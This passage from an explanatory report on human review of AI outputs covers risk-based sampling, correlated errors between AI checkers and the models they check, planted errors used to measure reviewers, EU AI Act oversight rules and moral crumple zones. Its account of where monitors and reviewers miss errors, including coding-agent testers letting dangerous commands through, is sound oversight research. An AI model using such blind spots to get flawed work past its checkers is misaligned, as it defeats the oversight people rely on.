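| Power | Make rejecting as easy as approving | Tested once, with mixed results |
| Power | Let reviewers stop the system | Untested |
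| Performance | Plant known errors and count how many reviewers catch | Inferred from baggage screening |

### Which outputs should people review?

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day, of which 50 are wrong. A proper review takes 6 minutes, and the reviewers have a combined 24 hours a day, enough to review 240 outputs. If they pick 240 at random, they will see 12 wrong ones on average and, with a detection rate of 0.8, catch 9.6 of them.

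Now suppose the office has a risk score that predicts which outputs are likely to be wrong, and the riskiest 200 contain 30 of the 50 errors. The other 800 contain 20 errors, so a random 40 of them contain one on average. Reviewers who check the riskiest 200 and a random 40 of the rest will see an average of 31 errors and catch 24.8, more than two and a half times as many as before with the same staff. If each error costs $500 when missed and $40 when caught, as in the one-task model, the change saves about $7,000 a day.

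The random part accounts for only 0.8 of those 24.8 catches. Its main purpose is to estimate the error rate in unreviewed work. Over 20 working days, reviewers would check 800 of these random outputs and catch about 16 errors. Since they catch only 80% of the errors in the outputs they review, the sample probably contained about 20, an error rate of 2.5%. At that rate, the 760 outputs that go out unreviewed each day contain about 19 errors. The estimate is rough, because with 16 catches the true rate could easily be from 1.5% to 4%. One day's sample is far too small to be useful for this estimate, since reviewers would find no errors in it on about 45% of days.

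Getting this information means catching fewer errors. If the 40 next-riskiest outputs contain three errors and a random 40 contain one, the office catches 1.6 fewer errors a day by sampling at random. But without a random sample, the office might not notice if its risk score stopped working, because reviewers would still find errors among the outputs they were given and nobody would be checking the rest.

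The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports choosing what to review by risk, since people added most when they decided only the statements on which the AI was unsure. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method, conformal prediction. The AI produces a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the system uses it without review. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they had to choose from the set. The method suits tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, such as classifying images, much better than tasks such as drafting a contract.

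Choosing outputs by risk may also help reviewers notice errors, because people doing visual searches miss fewer targets when targets are more common. In the example, 13% of the outputs reviewers see are wrong, compared with 5% of all outputs. Reviewers who know which 40 outputs are random may expect fewer errors in them and relax, so the office shouldn't identify those outputs.

### Can a second AI find the errors?

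The risk score could come from a second AI system that checks the first one's work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested this kind of checking by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, so several different checkers can find many more errors than the best one alone. The test didn't count false alarms, though, and an office that combines flags from several systems will also get false alarms from each of them.

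In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An office could ask its human reviewers to focus on finding missing information, ideally with a checklist of what the document should contain. People also struggle to spot omissions, so this division of work would need its own test.

A checker is least useful where it makes the same mistakes as the AI it checks. Those errors get a low risk score and end up among the 800 outputs that look safe. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer or were both accurate overall. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. A better checker may therefore catch more errors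 overall but share more of its remaining mistakes with the AI that wrote the draft.

Using a checker from another developer helps somewhat. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested whether 15 models from five families judged the same claims correctly. One measure used probes, simple programs that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors on this measure was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

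Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of the 50 errors. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same 4.5 errors on average, which is what a manager would expect from multiplying the two miss rates. With a correlation of 0.26 between their misses, that number rises to about 7.2, and with a correlation of 0.36, to about 8.3. Choosing a checker from a different model family therefore lets about one fewer error through each day, but the pair still misses considerably more than the manager would expect. The correlation may be higher in practice, because the study's models judged fixed claims and did not check each other's writing.

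A different kind of AI may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised "decision models" at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they put more effort into each judgement. However, the study counted disagreement with human raters as error, so some of the overlap may come from the raters' unwritten conventions or their disagreements with each other.

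Human reviewers are not a fully independent check. In Anthropic's test of coding agents, human testers stopped only six dangerous commands that the automated checker had allowed. But a person with access to the source can still look for errors that no AI system has flagged. This is another reason to keep the random sample and have people review it without seeing the checker's result.

### At what stage, and by whom?

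A person can review a letter or a contract once, between the draft and its use. When an agent does a longer task, a person can also review the work partway through, and the small study of such checks found that people caught mistakes before the agent built on them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related steps side by side. Some actions, such as a payment or an email to a customer, cannot be undone, so they need review before they happen, even if they fall in the middle of a unit.

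Reviewing outputs one at a time also can't fix a recurring fault. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose three layers of human oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist would correct an AI's report on one patient, a system designer would watch for declining performance across many patients, and a compliance officer could require the hospital to retrain the model. The framework comes from discussion among specialists, not from a trial. In the staffing example, if 15 of the 50 daily errors have the same cause, one change to the system could prevent more errors than 24 hours of random review would catch.

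Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions much better than beginners, so a reviewer's subject knowledge probably matters, and the employer has to maintain it. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer should not benefit from approval. For example, a salesperson who earns commission on a contract has a reason to overlook a doubtful clause in it. Using a separate reviewer adds work, because that person has to learn about a case that its author already knows.

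Adding a second reviewer to every output is often a poor use of staff. In the staffing example, assigning two people to each output would cut the number reviewed from 240 to 120. If those 120 are chosen at random from the riskiest 200, they contain 18 errors on average. Two reviewers who each independently catch 80% of errors would together catch 96% of them, or about 17.3, compared with 24.8 when each person works alone on different outputs. Real reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so pairs would catch fewer than 17.3. A second review makes more sense for a small number of decisions where one missed error would be extremely expensive.

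Reviewers need a quick way to check the AI's output, and experiments support showing them source passages more than showing them the AI's own explanation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which concerns technology for managing emergencies, suggests logging both the decision and what the operator could see when approving it. If an error gets through, such a log would help the employer tell whether the reviewer ignored the evidence or never had it.

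### How much time and power do reviewers need?

The right amount of time per output depends on how quickly the share of errors reviewers catch falls when they hurry. At three minutes per output, they could check 480 outputs a day: the riskiest 200 and 280 random others. These would contain 37 errors on average, and the change would be worthwhile if the reviewers still caught more than about 67% of them. If they checked all 1,000 outputs, they would have less than a minute and a half for each and would need to catch about half of the errors to match the original plan.

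There is no general rule for how fast reviewers can work before detection falls below these levels, since an invoice takes much less time to check than a lease. An employer could find the limit for its own work by giving reviewers different amounts of time to check documents with known errors. Without such a test, a target of 480 outputs a day may look like a doubling of productivity even if reviewers are catching fewer errors than before.

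Long sessions may also lower detection. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks with and without AI. These remedies are based on general research on fatigue. The coding-agent testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, but nobody has shown that a break would have restored their performance.

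A reviewer who finds an error must also be able to act on it. Sterz and colleagues call this causal power, and they warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. How much power a reviewer needs depends on the system. Someone working next to a factory robot needs a stop button, while a university admissions committee may only need to disregard the AI's recommendation and report the problem to the system's supplier.

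Formal power to overrule an AI may not be enough if it is hard to use. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a technology executive argues that oversight becomes ceremonial when managers have to defend every departure from an AI's recommendation. He recommends giving staff access to the alternatives the AI ranked lower and a practical way to disagree. This is one executive's opinion, but it fits the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which people objected less often to both wrong and correct figures when they had to type a correction. An employer who makes rejection easier should therefore expect more needless rejections as well as more justified ones.

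### How can an employer tell whether reviewers catch errors?

An office can count the errors its reviewers catch, but it doesn't know how many they miss. Catching ten errors a day could mean a detection rate of 90% or 10%. The office can measure the rate by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Airport security calls this method threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns afterwards that the threat was artificial. The airport can then calculate the share of these threats that each screener reports. Screeners also see threats more often, which might help them stay alert.

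Mitchell and colleagues propose the same approach for AI output and call the planted errors "canaries". A reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. In the staffing example, the office might plant five errors a day, which would take half an hour of the reviewers' combined 24 hours. After 20 working days it would have 100 results. If reviewers had caught 80, their true detection rate on such errors would probably lie between 71% and 87%. That range is narrow enough to judge the arrangement as a whole, but each of the four reviewers would have seen only about 25 planted errors, too few to rank the reviewers fairly.

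The result also depends on how hard the planted errors are to spot. In *EduPanel*, experts reviewing AI ratings of teaching videos detected 29% of planted errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. An employer who plants only glaring errors will overestimate how well reviewers do on real errors. Planting copies of errors that reviewers or customers found in earlier work is probably better, though this leaves out the kinds of error that nobody has noticed.

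Planted errors don't show how often reviewers reject good work. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the office also needs a second person to recheck some of the rejections. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both false alarms and missed mistakes for an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. People checked the 316 possible mistakes the system flagged to see how many were real. The researchers then planted 90 mistakes in copies of papers to estimate how many the system missed. The same two steps would work for a human reviewer.

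Some employers may prefer to watch for warning signs in reviewers' behaviour, such as faster reviews with no change in the approval rate. But reviewers may speed up because they have become careless or more skilled, or because the AI has improved. Planted errors can help tell these explanations apart. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well. An employer can reduce the first problem by reporting results for the team and the second by changing the planted errors often. Before the output reaches a customer, the employer must also remove any planted errors that reviewers missed.

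Several experiments described earlier, including those on coding agents and on doctors' replies to patients, used planted errors to test people once. No published trial appears to have tested whether planting errors regularly makes people better at reviewing AI output.

### What does EU law require?

In the European Union, the law will soon set some conditions for the job. The AI Act has a rule on human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives its text as amended in July 2026. A company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who do so must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

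- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

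These rules cover two groups of systems. INNOQ's *Annex III* lists the eight areas in the first group: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit scoring, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The second group is AI systems in products, such as medical devices, that certain EU safety laws already cover. A tool that drafts marketing letters belongs to neither group. But a system can count as high-risk even if a person uses its output to make the decision. The European Commission gives the example of an employment agency whose caseworkers use AI recommendations to match jobseekers with vacancies. It notes that the caseworkers may rely heavily on the system to handle large numbers of applications.

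These requirements do not apply yet. Under an amending regulation adopted by the European Union in July 2026, they will apply to the eight listed areas from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products from 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* describes these as fixed dates for the delayed rules. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

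Article 14 mainly concerns whether overseers understand the system and can override or stop it, and the staffing rule in Article 26 concerns who they are and what support they get. Apart from the requirement for biometric identification, neither specifies which outputs people must review, at what stage, or how long they should spend on each. Neither sets a minimum error detection rate or requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since a warning did not stop many students in the life-support experiment from over-relying on their aid. A company could therefore give its reviewers training, authority and a stop button and still not know whether they catch any errors.

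### Can oversight rules make bad systems look safe?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that rules of this kind can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made by an algorithm alone, some told officials to use their own discretion, and some called for "meaningful" human involvement. (Green uses "human oversight" for a person's judgement on each individual decision, which is closer to what this report calls human review.)

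Green starts from evidence that people are bad at judging which of an algorithm's outputs are wrong. If so, a rule that requires them to do it gives little protection, but it reassures the public and lets a government adopt a system it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon. In Green's main example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court required a list of warnings about the scores and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use the scores if they may only accompany sentences judges would have chosen anyway, and that if the scores do affect sentences, judges' discretion is a poor defence against wrong scores.

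Agencies and suppliers can also promote a tool as reliable, then play down its role when it is criticized. Austria's public employment service, for instance, promoted an algorithm for assessing jobseekers as objective and precise, but described it as only a "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limitations.

Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to justify its use in writing and show evidence that the proposed human review works. The agency could go ahead only after public review and approval. In the staffing example, the institution would have to demonstrate the detection rate of 0.8 instead of assuming it.

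Sterz and colleagues accept that people often fail at oversight, but argue that it can be effective under four conditions. The person needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. This answers the claim that oversight can't work, but much of Green's argument still holds, because an agency can announce that a person is in charge without meeting any of these conditions.

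Green discusses two public bodies where human reviewers performed very differently. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores reports of possible child neglect, and staff decide which families to investigate. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. In London, police officers decided whether to act on matches from a live facial recognition system, and they judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate. The child-welfare staff may have done better because they had other information about the family, while the officers had little information beyond the two faces. Neither result comes from an experiment that could confirm this explanation.

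The evidence on generative AI since 2021 is similarly mixed. The law students in the Los Angeles study did much better than the coding-agent testers. Green also sets a demanding standard by asking whether people can do the job reliably. A reviewer who catches a third of the errors is unreliable but may still be worth paying for if the errors are expensive. The danger Green describes is that an organisation will treat that reviewer as if they caught nearly all the errors, and so choose a riskier system.

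### Who takes the blame when review fails?

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) had already named the result after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

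One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a headline.

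*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to generative AI. In its example, a medical chatbot recommends a drug the patient shouldn't take, and the nurse assigned to check the chatbot is blamed for missing the error. Research on self-driving vehicles suggests that people tend to assign blame this way. According to *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), earlier studies found that people held even the occupants of fully automated vehicles responsible for crashes, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee the harm.

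Later writers have objected that an operator can have too little control and still be partly at fault. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) agrees that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue rather than the most culpable, but it sets out conditions under which blaming that person is fair. *What's my role?* (2024) applies a similar analysis to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It treats the safety driver as blameworthy for not watching for a collision and for intervening late, but it also notes that Uber did not monitor the driver's attention, because the company had underestimated how much people relax when they trust an automated system.

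The staffing example shows why an employer shouldn't put all the blame on its reviewers. Of the roughly 25 errors that still get through each day, about 19 are in outputs that nobody reviewed, because the employer paid for 24 hours of review instead of 100. Reviewers approved the other six. They may have missed some of those through carelessness, but an employer that has measured a detection rate of 80% knows in advance that its reviewers will miss about six errors a day.
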